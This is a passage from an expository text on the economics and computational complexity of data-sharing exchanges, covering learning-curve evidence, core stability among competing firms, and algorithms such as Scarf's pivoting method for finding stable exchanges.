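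Measurements on large models mostly show diminishing returns from more data. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) fits a power law to the training loss of models given between 5,000 and 1 million images, excluding runs in which training failed. The exponent is 0.03, so doubling the number of images removes only about 2% of the loss that more data could remove. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated driver's errors also follow a power law and level off after about 20,000 scenes. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a power law for Waymo's driving models too, but as a function of computing power, with the model growing along with the dataset. This makes it weaker evidence about an agent that receives more data and keeps the same model.

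Smaller models are less predictable. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained standard methods on 72 datasets, using many different amounts of data. They found that 10.3% of the error curves were significantly non-convex, which makes the payoff non-concave. Counting curves where extra data increased the error, 14.3% were ill-behaved. The true share may be higher, because the test treats a curve as well-behaved unless there is strong evidence against it. How often curves are ill-behaved depends heavily on the method.

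| Learning method | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Standardizing the input variables removed most of the problem for the neural network, so an agent can influence the shape of its own payoff.

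Some of the neural networks in these tests improved suddenly after a flat stretch, which is closer to the all-or-nothing payoffs in the three-agent example. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows the same pattern on an artificial task where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of a few hidden inputs are switched on. The error stays high until the dataset reaches a critical size, then drops. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar threshold, below which a network does not learn the relevant features. An agent whose own dataset is already past the threshold may still have a concave payoff, because it faces only the later part of the curve.

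The shape of an agent's payoff curve also depends on its goal. Novikov points out that scoring each answer as right or wrong can turn a curve with diminishing returns into an S-shaped one. Similarly, a hospital that can't use its model until a regulator approves it has an all-or-nothing payoff, even if the model's accuracy improves smoothly.

### Data from somebody else

Most of these curves measure the effect of adding data from the same source, but an exchange brings in data from other places. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, pooled intensive-care records from three American health systems. Pooling raised the average AUC (the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not) from 0.810 to 0.816. It helped most when a hospital had little data, and hospitals' own models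 became competitive after a few thousand examples. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) likewise finds that outside data loses its value as a hospital's own data accumulates. The returns diminish, as the theorem requires, but they are so small that even modest costs could make not sharing the stable outcome.

Outside data can also make a model worse. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 hospitals. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01. At another hospital, data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

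The loss was much larger in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), where adding two outside collections of breast scans lowered the AUC from 0.737 to 0.620. The outside scans were all abnormal, so a model could do well in training by recognising where a scan came from.

Harmful data does not by itself prevent a core-stable exchange from existing, because a payoff function can decrease as data is added and still be concave. An agent could also ignore any data that makes its model worse. A concave payoff stays concave when the agent can discard data, because the best use of the average of two bundles is at least as good as the average of the best uses of each. The agent needs a reliable way to tell which data is harmful.

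A payoff that falls at first and later rises above zero cannot be concave. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives some evidence of this pattern. Robots pooled their experience to improve a shared policy, and success rates generally rose with the number of robots, for example from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96 on a phone-packaging task. But small fleets sometimes ended up with a worse policy than they started with. In such cases, sharing data with a few partners could be worse than sharing with none, even if sharing with many would help.

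### Rising costs and fixed costs

Song and colleagues justify convex costs by supposing that an agent first shares the records that cost it least to share. A hospital might start with records whose patients have already agreed to their use, then move on to those that need new permission or more careful anonymisation. If every record costs the same to share, the total cost is linear, and so still convex.

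But much of the cost may come before an agent shares anything. Experts had to convert the records of the three health systems to a common format before Burkhart and colleagues could train a model on them together. Shen and colleagues note that medical institutions need years of planning and complex standardisation before they can combine data. Such costs are not convex, because sharing the first record costs nearly as much as sharing all of them.

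Suppose agent i pays F_i once to convert its data and can then share it with any number of partners for free. A group is viable if each member i gets a payoff of at least F_i from the other members' data. The union of two viable groups is viable because more data never lowers a payoff, so there is a largest viable group.

The exchange in which members of the largest viable group share everything with each other, and everyone else stays out, is core-stable. The agents who share in a blocking coalition would all have to cover their costs, so they would form a viable group and already belong to the largest one. They would therefore receive no more data than they do now, at the same cost. For example, if conversion costs each of the three hospitals 0.6, no pair is viable, because each member would get only 0.5. All three together get 0.667 each, so the full exchange is core-stable even though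 the costs are not convex.

Legal agreements are different because an agent may need a new one for each partner. Suppose each hospital pays 0.2 per recipient, however much data it shares. Averaging the three pairs' exchanges now gives each hospital a payoff of 0.5 minus two fees, which is a utility of 0.1 instead of 0.3, so the proof fails. A core-stable exchange still exists. If hospital 1 gives all its data to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each gets a utility of 0.3. No coalition can do better, because a hospital that receives data from one other adds 0.3 to the coalition's total utility, and one that receives data from two adds only 0.267.

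More generally, a fee of F per recipient exceeds a cost proportional to the amount shared by at most F. If payoffs are concave and there are n agents, some exchange is therefore ε-core-stable with ε = (n − 1)F. With ten hospitals and a fee of 0.01, ε is 0.09. This is only an upper limit, and in the example with three hospitals the true value is zero. Entry fees alone therefore do limited harm to stability. The three-agent example with entry fees has no core-stable exchange because each agent also faces a prohibitive cost for taking a second partner. An exclusive contract could have the same effect.

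Losing a competitive advantage is the cost that fits this model least well. The cost c_i depends only on what agent i shares, so it can include the customers a company loses by sharing data with a rival, but not those it loses when two of its rivals exchange data with each other.

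## Stability among competitors

If two delivery companies pool their traffic data, a third may lose customers without having given or received anything. Economists call such an effect on bystanders an externality. Without externalities, a coalition that wants to leave can ignore what everyone else will do next. Competitors have to consider it, because the number of customers they get after leaving depends partly on how accurate the outsiders' predictions are.

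Suppose four firms each own one dataset. A firm's accuracy is the number of other firms' datasets it can use, and the firms divide the customers in proportion to their accuracy. In the full exchange, each has an accuracy of 3 and 25% of the market. If two firms leave and share only with each other, their market shares depend on what the other two do.

| What the two outsiders do | Accuracy of each leaver | Accuracy of each outsider | Share of each leaver |
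|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything with each other | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Stop sharing | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Keep supplying everybody | 3 | 1 | 37.5% |
| Keep copies of the leavers' data | 1 | 3 | 12.5% |

### What outsiders might do

The most cautious assumption is that outsiders respond as harmfully as they can. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) defines two versions of the core based on this assumption. In the α-core, a coalition can object only if it has a single plan that gives its members what they want whatever the outsiders do. In the β-core, it can object if it has a suitable reply to each thing the outsiders might do. Objecting is easier in the second case because the coalition can choose its plan after seeing what the outsiders do.

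The two versions are equivalent for competitors that exchange data. If the outsiders can no longer use the leavers' data, they harm the leavers most by sharing all their own data with each other, which gives every outsider the highest accuracy it can reach. This is true whatever the leavers plan to do, so it makes no difference who moves first.

Aumann argued that retaliation matters because people often play the same game many times, so a group may pass up a temporary gain if the others can punish it later. He showed that the payoffs no coalition can upset in an endlessly repeated game are exactly the payoffs in the β-core. The usual objection is that outsiders would not ruin themselves to punish somebody else. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, points out that if each of two firms can drive the other's profit to zero, then every division of their maximum joint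 profit is stable, including one that gives a firm nothing.

This objection is weaker for data exchange because the market shares always add up to 1, so the outsiders gain whatever the leavers lose. Individual outsiders may still prefer a different arrangement. If one of five firms leaves, the other four get 25% each by sharing everything, but three of them could get 33% each by excluding the fourth.

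Another assumption is that the outsiders split up and act separately. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, used it for countries that negotiate over pollution, and Chander later applied it to games in general under the name γ-core. It works well for cartels. Suppose three identical firms earn 36 in total as a cartel, or 12 each. If they form two competing firms instead, each of the two earns 16, and if all three compete, each earns 9. A firm that leaves the cartel therefore earns 16 if the other two stay together but only 9 if they split up, so the cartel is stable only if the other two would split up when one leaves.

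If the outsiders stay together, the corresponding set is the δ-core. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) finds that competing firms always have a non-empty γ-core, but their δ-core is empty if there are enough of them. With more than two firms, the δ-core is also empty if demand is high enough or the firms' costs are similar enough.

Chander defends the γ-core with a repeated game in which firms decide in each period whether to cooperate. After one of three firms leaves, the other two refuse to form a smaller group, because each expects to do better once all three agree. That reasoning does not apply to data exchange among rivals. In the example above, if one firm leaves and the other two keep sharing data, those two have the whole market, so they have no reason to stop. Assuming they would stop makes leaving look more attractive than it is,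 unless perhaps their contract lapses when any member withdraws.

The simplest assumption is that outsiders change nothing when a coalition leaves. Aumann's strong equilibrium uses this assumption, requiring that no coalition can gain by changing its members' strategies while everyone else's stay the same. *Core and Stable Sets of Exchange Economies with Externalities* (Graziano, Meo and Yannelis, 2021) assumes that outsiders keep the bundles they had. With ordinary goods, this can count the same goods twice. In one of the paper's examples, there is a single unit of one good, and two agents can leave and divide the whole unit while the third still consumes its share. With data, leavers and outsiders can actually use the same goods, because the outsiders may have kept copies. But for data, "change nothing" could mean either that outsiders keep their copies or that they keep supplying the leavers.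 In the table, the leavers' share is three times as large in the second case.

Graziano and colleagues call their two versions of the no-change assumption γ-dominance and δ-dominance, but neither matches the γ-core or δ-core of the cartel literature.

Bloch and van den Nouweland (2014), in *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games*, looked for axioms that would settle which prediction a coalition should make about outsiders. The only rule that satisfies one plausible set of conditions has the coalition expect outsiders to keep their existing groups, but only the pessimistic rule guarantees that separate coalitions never lose by merging.

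Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi, in *Expectations, cores, and strategy-proofness under externalities*, show for indivisible goods that the core is larger when coalitions fear a wider range of reactions. It is largest when agents fear every possible reaction and smallest when they are optimistic. Assuming the worst reaction therefore gives the weakest existence results for stable exchanges and the strongest non-existence results.

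### When customers always choose the best

Tang, Chaudhury, Song and Mehta, in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026), assume that when a group of firms leaves an exchange, the remaining firms react in the way that is worst for the group. The two sides stop sharing data with each other, and the remaining firms share everything among themselves. Firm i has an accuracy P_i that never falls when it receives more data. Its utility is its market share, which rises with its own accuracy and falls with everyone else's. In the paper's exchange tables, x_ij is the fraction of firm j's data that firm i receives, the reverse of the order used so far.

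In the first of the two markets, every customer goes to the most accurate firm, and firms that tie split the customers equally. If three identical firms share all their data, each gets 1/3 of the market. If two of them share only with each other, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

Tang and colleagues prove that a core-stable exchange always exists even under such intense competition, provided that the accuracy functions are continuous. Their proof starts from the fact that every member of a blocking coalition must end up with some customers, and so must tie for first place. A coalition S can therefore block only if its members can all reach the same accuracy using their own data, and no outsider can exceed that accuracy when the outsiders share all their data with each other. Let P_S be the highest accuracy that S can reach in this way and u_S the market share that each member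 then gets. This share is 1/|S| if no outsider ties with them and smaller otherwise.

If there are no candidates, nobody can block any exchange, so all are stable. Otherwise, let S* be the candidate with the highest u_S, or the largest of these if several tie. The members of S* carry out their best exchange, and the others share everything with each other.

If the firms are identical and each firm's accuracy is the number of datasets it receives, S* is a bare majority. With five firms, three that exchange data each reach an accuracy of 2, while the other two can reach only 1, so each of the three gets 1/3 of the market. A group of two would lose to the other three, and a group of four or five would split the market into smaller shares. If one firm could beat all the others even when they pooled everything, S* would be that firm alone.

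To see why the exchange is stable, suppose a coalition T could block it. T must be a candidate, and its members can get at most u_T each. There are three cases:

1. T and S* have a member in common. That member gains by leaving, so u_T is higher than u_S*. But S* has the highest share of any candidate.
2. T and S* have no member in common, and T can beat all its outsiders outright. Those outsiders include S*, so P_T is higher than P_S*. But no outsider can exceed the accuracy of S*, and T is among its outsiders, so P_T cannot be higher.
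3. T and S* have no member in common, and T can at best tie with its outsiders. Neither group can then beat the other, so P_T and P_S* are equal. The two groups together are also a candidate, since each can continue its own exchange. The firms outside both groups have fewer partners than before, so no new firm joins the tie for first place and u for the combined group is at least u_S*. But S* was the largest candidate with the highest share.

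The result depends on how the outsiders react. Suppose they split up instead, and consider four identical firms. Any two that left together would have an accuracy of 1 while the other two had 0, so each of the pair would get half the market. In every exchange at least two of the four firms have less than half the market, so those two can block it and the core is empty.

A stable exchange can also be bad for customers. With ten identical firms, six share with each other and reach an accuracy of 5, while the full exchange would give all ten an accuracy of 9. The six have no reason to prefer the full exchange, because the model fixes the total number of customers, however accurate the predictions are.

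### When customers respond gradually

Many customers do not choose the most accurate firm, perhaps because they like another firm's app or already have an account there. In the second market, firm i's share is

u_i = g(P_i) / Σ_j g(P_j),

where g is increasing and g(0) = 0. The four-firm example at the start used the linear version, g(P) = P. A firm with slightly worse predictions than the leader now keeps some customers, and this is enough to make stable exchanges disappear.

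Suppose three firms are identical, and firms 1 and 2 share all their data and exclude firm 3. If all customers choose the most accurate firm, firm 3 cannot break up this arrangement, because to win customers it would have to tie with firm 1, which would then get no more than the half of the market it already has. If customers respond gradually to accuracy, firm 3 can offer firm 1 its whole dataset in return for a tenth of firm 1's. Firm 1 then has an accuracy of 1, firm 3 has 0.1 and firm 2 has 0. Firm 1's market share rises from 50% to 91%, and firm 3's rises from 0 to 9%. Firm 2 can then make firm 3 the same kind of offer.

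Any two of the three firms can take the whole market and divide it however they like by choosing how much data one gives the other in return. This is the same game as the majority vote, which has no core, except that the firms use data instead of money to divide the gains. If customers instead always choose the best product, two firms can only split the market equally or give all of it to one of them, so an excluded firm cannot bid for a partner by accepting a smaller share.

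Since there may be no stable exchange, Tang and colleagues ask how close one can get, using the multiplicative version of approximate stability. (Its β has nothing to do with Aumann's β-core.) For n ≥ 3 identical firms whose accuracy is the amount of data they receive from others, the smallest β for which a β-stable exchange exists is

β* = max over k of n · g(k − 1) / [(n − k) · g(n − k − 1) + k · g(k − 1)],

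where the first term in the denominator is 0 when k = n. The formula describes k firms that leave the full exchange. Each then has k − 1 other datasets, and each of the n − k outsiders has n − k − 1. Dividing a leaver's new share by its old share of 1/n gives the fraction.

For three firms with a linear response, a firm that leaves alone gets nothing, and three firms that leave together get what they already have. Two firms that leave together get 1/2 each instead of 1/3, so β* is 1.5.

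No other exchange is more stable than the full exchange. A coalition of at most half the firms cannot gain by leaving the full exchange, because the remaining firms will have at least as much data as the coalition. A larger coalition of k of the n firms can gain, but in an unequal exchange the k firms with the smallest shares together have less than k/n of the market, so they have even more to gain by leaving than k firms in the full exchange.

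| Firms | β*, linear response | Firms that leave | β*, quadratic response | Firms that leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.500 | 2 | 1.500 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 3 | 1.333 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.250 | 3 or 4 | 1.429 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.250 | 7 | 1.364 | 7 |
| 100 | 1.211 | 71 | 1.338 | 67 |
| Limit | 1.207 | 71% | 1.333 | 67% |

With a hundred firms and a linear response, the best coalition can raise each member's share from 1% to 1.21%. Whether a firm would leave for that gain depends on what leaving costs, but a firm with thin profit margins might well value a fifth more customers.

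The threshold rises as customers become more sensitive to accuracy. If g(P) = P^r, the limit for many firms approaches 2 as r grows, because a bare majority can take nearly the whole market and double its members' shares. A stable exchange still exists when all customers choose the best, even though a bare majority can double its shares there too, because the excluded firms then cannot lure any of its members away. The excluded firms can do so if customers respond even a little less sharply.

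The model may be less stable than real markets, partly because it counts only other firms' data towards accuracy, so a firm with no partners has no customers. Tang and colleagues extend the formula to other cases by replacing g(m) with the market weight of a firm that has m other datasets. For three firms, β* falls from 1.5 to 1.2 if a firm's own data counts as much as each of the others', and to 1.03 if it counts ten times as much.

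The fixed number of customers matters too. Two of three firms would have no reason to leave the full exchange if including the third made the market at least 1.5 times as large.

A coalition can gain by leaving only if it can also take its data back. If everyone keeps copies of what they received in the full exchange, the coalition cannot make any outsider less accurate by leaving.

### Sharing revenue equally

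The excluded firm's offer works because the firm accepts a small share of the market. Tang and colleagues show that a stable arrangement exists again if every coalition must pool its members' market revenue and split it equally. The firms then form separate groups whose members share all their data and revenue with each other.

Their procedure resembles top trading cycles. For each possible group, it calculates the revenue per member if the group shared everything and all the outsiders did too. It forms the group with the highest figure, removes its members, and repeats with the remaining firms. Any coalition that might leave later has a member whose group formed before or at the same time as the other members' groups. The coalition was still available when that group formed, and it offered no more per member, so that member has no reason to join. The proof doesn't require identical firms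 or any particular accuracy function, as long as extra data never makes a firm less accurate.

With three identical firms, two form a group and get 1/2 each. The third can still offer its data, but a firm that accepted would have to split the revenue equally and would be no better off. With ten identical firms and a linear response, seven form a group and get 12.5% of the market each, while the other three form a second group and get 4.2% each. The equal-split rule makes the exclusion of weaker groups stable, and no firm in the larger group would gain by returning to the full exchange, where each firm would get 10%.

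Firms would probably not adopt the equal-division rule. In the three-firm example, the two partners earn the same amount anyway, so they never need to transfer money. The rule matters only because it prevents firms 1 and 3 from making an unequal deal that would benefit both. Neither firm would want to enforce equal division, and the group they left may be unable to. Reciprocity has the same problem, since a platform's rules stop binding those who leave it.

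Firms that differ have further reasons to object to pooling revenue. A firm with better engineers would earn more than its partners from the same data and would have to give them part of the difference. In a group of seven, a firm keeps only a seventh of the revenue it earns by improving its service, so it has less reason to improve. Competition authorities would probably object too, since rivals who pool their revenue closely resemble a cartel.

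Firms would not need to pool revenue if partners had to swap equal amounts of data. If firm 3 could get only as much data from firm 1 as it gave, the two would have the same accuracy and market share, so firm 1 could not get more than half the market and would stay with firm 2. The rule would work for three identical firms, but only if it also bound coalitions that leave.

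## Finding and checking a stable exchange

A proof that a core-stable exchange exists may not give a practical way to find it. For example, the fixed-point theorem behind reciprocal exchanges guarantees that a suitable table of fractions exists but doesn't give its entries. A platform has to calculate the table, and the agents may want to check it. Going through every coalition works for a handful of agents, but 60 agents can form more than 10^18 coalitions.

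### Classes of hard problems

An algorithm is efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, such as n² or n³ for n agents. Many problems have no known efficient algorithm. Computer scientists sort them into classes, five of which matter for data exchange.

- NP contains yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. An example is 3SAT, which gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Finding such a choice may be hard, but checking one is easy.
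- coNP contains questions in which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this exchange core-stable?" belongs here when payoffs are concave and costs convex, because a coalition and its deviation prove that the answer is no.
- PPAD contains search problems whose solution must exist because of an argument about paths. Imagine a huge network of one-way paths in which each point has at most one way in and one way out. Anyone standing at the start of a path knows that it has an end, but may have to walk for an exponentially long time to reach it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is the best-known problem of this type.
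- PLS contains search problems in which every candidate has a score, and an efficient rule either finds a better candidate or confirms that it cannot. Repeating the rule must eventually lead to a solution, but this can take exponentially many steps.
- CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS.

A problem is hard for a class if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class, and it is complete if it also belongs to the class. Hardness concerns the worst case, so many instances of a hard problem may be easy.

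### Is a given exchange stable?

When sharing is free, we can check efficiently whether an exchange is core-stable by removing agents one at a time. When sharing is costly, Song and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, even if payoffs are linear and costs are convex. A core-stable exchange always exists under those conditions, so a platform could have one without any efficient way to confirm that it is stable.

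The proof turns a 3SAT problem into an exchange. One agent gives its data to everybody, and nobody else shares anything. Each variable in the formula has a "true" agent and a "false" agent, each clause has an agent, and further agents connect them. Each of these agents could do slightly better, but only if the agents it depends on joined the same coalition and sent it nearly all their data. The dependencies form a loop, so a blocking coalition must include every clause agent and, for each variable, either the "true" or the "false" agent.

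A clause agent can share the equivalent of three whole datasets before its cost becomes prohibitive. It must supply the next agent in the loop and every coalition member that makes part of its clause false. For the clause "a or b or not c", those members are "a is false", "b is false" and "c is true". If all three are in the coalition, the clause agent would have to share four datasets, so it will not join. A blocking coalition therefore exists exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause.

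The fast test fails because it relies on every agent welcoming new partners. When sharing is costly, supplying one partner can make supplying another too expensive, so the members of a coalition must be compatible with one another. Agents who might leave face the same difficulty and may never find a coalition that could gain by leaving.

Checking becomes efficient again if only small coalitions are considered. Among 27 agents, there are 134 million coalitions but only 3,303 with at most three members. For each of these, finding the exchange that makes the smallest of the members' gains as large as possible means maximising a concave function, which standard methods do efficiently.

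### Does a stable exchange exist?

Without concave payoffs and convex costs, a core-stable exchange may not exist, and Song and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. They again build a loop of agents from a 3SAT formula, this time with all-or-nothing payoffs and a small cost for each recipient. They then connect the loop to their three-agent example that has no core-stable exchange, with one agent belonging to both. The payoffs in that example are tiny compared with those in the loop.

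If the formula can be satisfied, everyone the loop needs can exchange data. The agent that belongs to both parts then gains enough from the loop that it doesn't need its two other partners, who exchange data with each other. If the formula can't be satisfied, no exchange within the loop is stable. That agent and its two other partners can then exchange only with each other, and whatever exchange they choose, some of them can do better by leaving it.

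Deciding whether a core-stable exchange exists may be even harder than the problems in NP. Presenting such an exchange would prove that the answer is "yes", but there may be no efficient way to check that it is stable.

### Can one find an exchange that must exist?

If payoffs are concave and costs are convex, a core-stable exchange always exists, but Song and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-hard. Their proof starts from stable fractional hypergraph matching. Suppose people want to spend their time in groups of three, and each person ranks up to three possible groups. A fractional matching gives each group a share of time, so that the shares of any one person's groups add up to at most 1. It is stable if every possible group has a member whose time is already filled by groups they like at least as much. A stable matching always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

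To turn this into a data exchange, Song and colleagues represent each person by an agent and add two helper agents for each group. One helper trades with the three people and the other helper. Its payoff is the smallest fraction of data that any of these four gives it, and its cost depends on the largest fraction it gives any of them, so it gains nothing from uneven sharing. The other helper's payoff and cost keep the amounts flowing in each direction almost equal. The group's share of time is this common fraction. A person's cost is prohibitive if they share more than one whole dataset in total, which corresponds to the limit on their time.

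Each person values the helper's data by how they rank the group, for example 111 for their favourite, 110 for the next and 100 for the last. If a group is not already exchanging everything, its three people and two helpers can leave together and do so. Both helpers would gain, so if the exchange is core-stable, at least one of the three people must not gain. If the group is that person's second choice, leaving would give them a utility of 110, so they must already have at least that much. This is possible only if they spend at least 10/11 of their time in their two favourite groups. More extreme values can bring this fraction as close to 1 as the matching problem requires.

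This proof uses only coalitions of five members, so finding a stable exchange remains PPAD-hard even if larger coalitions cannot block, although one can then efficiently check whether a proposed exchange is stable.

The matching problem is hard when the allowed error is 1/2^(20E⁴), where E is the number of possible groups. For ten groups, that error is 1/2^200,000. The proof therefore leaves open whether there is an efficient way to find an exchange that is stable to within, say, 0.01.

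### Scarf's pivoting method

Scarf proves that balanced games have a non-empty core by following a path of steps, and Song and colleagues turn this proof into an algorithm for data exchange. For each coalition, the algorithm first goes through every combination of utilities that are multiples of ε and keeps those that the members can approximately achieve by exchanging data among themselves. If no utility exceeds B, a coalition of k agents has at most about (B/ε)^k combinations to test.

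Every combination it keeps becomes a column in two matrices. In the coalition matrix, the column contains 1 for each member and 0 for everyone else. In the utility matrix, it contains each member's utility and a very large number for everyone else. Each agent also has a column for staying alone, with a utility of 0.

The algorithm looks for a set of n columns, where n is the number of agents, that meets two conditions:

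- The columns have non-negative weights such that, for every agent, the weights of the columns containing that agent add up to 1.
- For every column in the whole list, some agent has at least as much utility in each of the chosen columns as in that one.

If a set meets both conditions, the agents can carry out the weighted average of the chosen exchanges. By the averaging argument, each agent gets at least the average of its utilities in those exchanges. So every listed deviation has a member who would not gain from it. Any other deviation is at most slightly better than a listed one, so the exchange is approximately core-stable.

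The algorithm keeps one set of columns that meets the weight condition, called the cardinal basis, and one that meets the utility condition, called the ordinal basis. The two sets share all but one column. In each round, the algorithm adds the column found only in the ordinal basis to the cardinal basis, which forces another column out, as in the simplex method for linear programmes. It then removes this second column from the ordinal basis, where exactly one other column can replace it. The algorithm stops when the two sets are identical.

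The three agents who could not settle are a small example. Agent 1 prefers to swap with agent 2, agent 2 with agent 3, and agent 3 with agent 1. Each gets 0.25 from swapping with its favourite partner and 0.125 from swapping with the other. We now assume that payoffs are concave and costs convex, so the agents can mix these swaps without losing anything. We list only the three swaps and the option of staying alone.

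| Round | Cardinal basis | Ordinal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1}, {2}, {3} | {2}, {3}, {2, 3} |
| 1 | {1}, {3}, {2, 3} | {3}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} |
| 2 | {1}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} |
| 3 | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} |

In round 1, either {2} or {3} could leave the cardinal basis, and the table shows the case where {2} leaves. At the end, each pair has a weight of 1/2, so each agent does half of each of its two swaps and gets at least 0.1875. No full swap can block this exchange, because each includes an agent who would get only 0.125.

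### Tests on road delays

Song and colleagues tested the method on a task that Bhaskara and colleagues used earlier. Each agent is a driver with a route through a street network of about 4,400 junctions and 9,600 road segments. The driver has between 4 and 9 measurements of the delay on each segment of its route and wants to estimate the average delays more precisely. Its payoff is the reduction in the variance of these estimates, summed over the route, minus a small penalty for each measurement it shares.

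The tests used 3 to 27 agents, with 20 random instances of each size. They included only coalitions of three, with ε set to 0.1. The method needed 238 rounds on average and 1,434 at most. In one place the paper describes the growth in rounds as linear in the number of agents, and in another as roughly quadratic. Both are much slower than the exponential growth possible in the worst case.

Building the matrices took most of the time. The following instances with 27 agents took the least and the most time on a laptop.

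| Instance | Columns | Building the matrices | Pivoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 533 | 151 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Slowest | 9,198 | 9,822 seconds | 118 seconds |

So the rounds, which are the source of the theoretical difficulty, were not a problem at this size. But the matrices grow quickly. A hundred agents can form 55 times as many groups of three as 27 agents can, and reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 can multiply the number of combinations for each group by 1,000. Without a limit on coalition size, 27 agents with ten possible utility levels each would have more than 10^28 combinations. The tests therefore do not show that the method is practical for full core stability, and a coalition of four might still block the exchanges it found.

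An ε of 0.1 is also rather large for this task. Given the ranges the tests sampled from, an agent with the shortest route, five segments, starts with a total variance of about 0.3 or 0.4. The test therefore ignores gains that could remove a quarter or more of that agent's uncertainty. Song and colleagues do not report how often a simpler exchange, such as no sharing, would also have been stable to within 0.1.

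### Finding reciprocal exchanges

When sharing is free, the full exchange is core-stable but usually not reciprocal, so requiring reciprocity makes a stable exchange harder to find. Bhaskara and colleagues, who also use Scarf's lemma, know of no efficient method in general, but they find an exchange that no pair can block with a reciprocal exchange of its own.

In a reciprocal exchange between two agents, both get the same utility. A platform can therefore match the pair that would get the highest utility, set those two aside, and repeat with the rest. If two agents are not matched with each other, whichever was matched earlier already gets at least as much utility as it would from the other. This method also gives agents no reason to hide their data or tasks.

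But the method can leave large gains unused. In the earlier reciprocity example with agents A, B and C, A and C can each get 0.4 by exchanging with each other, while A and B can each get only 0.2. The method therefore matches A with C and leaves B with nothing. The reciprocal exchange among all three gives A 0.6, B 0.2 and C 0.5, so the three can block the result.

Akrami and colleagues give an algorithm that takes all coalitions into account. It finds an ε-core-stable exchange in which every agent's surplus is between −ε and ε. They make two assumptions:

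- Changing the fraction of a dataset that an agent receives by a changes its utility by at most La, for some constant L. For the hospitals that estimate an average with one unit of data each, L is 1.
- Giving an agent more of one dataset never raises the credit that others earn for the data they give it. The Shapley value has this property if data has diminishing returns.

The algorithm keeps the exchange ε-core-stable by means of the no-cycle test, with an arrow from agent i to agent j whenever i withholds more than ε/(nL) of its data from j. It never creates a cycle, and it repeatedly lowers the largest surpluses:

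1. Stop if no surplus is more than ε/n. The surpluses add up to 0, so in that case none is below −ε either.
2. Collect the agents with the largest surpluses in a group S. Start with the largest surplus and keep adding the next one until there is a gap of more than ε/n².
3. If an agent outside S withholds data from a member of S, so that there is an arrow between them, increase what it gives that member. The member's utility rises, so its surplus falls.
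4. If there is no such arrow, choose an outsider that depends substantially on data from S, and reduce what the members of S give it. Their surpluses fall because they earn less credit.

Step 4 can create new arrows from S to the outsider, but these cannot complete a cycle because no arrow leads back into S. However, when one member gives the outsider less, other members may earn more credit for what they give. The algorithm therefore reduces their gifts in turn, by small amounts, until no member's surplus is higher than before and at least one is lower. No member's surplus falls by more than ε/(2n³) in this step, so the outsiders' surpluses cannot overtake those in S.

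In the full exchange among A, B and C, the surpluses are −0.9, 0.9 and 0. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the algorithm reduces what B gives A. Each step lowers B's surplus by about 0.002, and after about 470 steps it is 0.033, which is small enough for the algorithm to stop. B then gives A about 13% of its data, close to the 10% that would make the exchange exactly reciprocal.

Each step lowers the sorted list of surpluses lexicographically, meaning that the largest surplus that changes becomes smaller, but those below it may become larger. The process must end, but it may take exponentially many steps. The sum of the squared surpluses would be a better measure of progress if every step lowered it by a reasonable amount. Reducing gifts from S always does, but increasing gifts to S can raise the sum. If one outsider gives a member more, other outsiders may earn less credit for their gifts to that member,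 and they may already be giving everything they have.

The algorithm puts the problem in PLS if L/ε grows no faster than a power of the number of agents. Akrami and colleagues also adapt their existence proof to show that the problem is in PPAD. The set of exchanges in that proof has a condition for every possible cycle, too many to list. They therefore place the set inside a box and move any point outside the set to the nearest point in it, which they can find without listing the conditions. With the bound on L/ε, the problem is in both PLS and PPAD, and therefore in CLS, which suggests that it is easier than the hardest problems in PPAD. Akrami and colleagues do not prove that it is hard for any class, so it may have an efficient algorithm.

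Both of their assumptions matter. Without a restriction on how credit behaves, they suspect the problem is PPAD-complete. If datasets are worth more together than separately, increasing one agent's gifts to S can raise the surpluses of other members, and the algorithm may make no progress.

Bhaskara and colleagues show that finding the reciprocal exchange with the highest total utility is NP-hard when data has diminishing returns and credit is assigned by Shapley value. If one allows a small imbalance, an efficient algorithm comes within a roughly logarithmic factor of the highest total. Another can come as close as desired when utilities depend only on the amount of data and credit is proportional to the amount given. Neither algorithm guarantees a stable exchange.

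### Removing the weakest competitor

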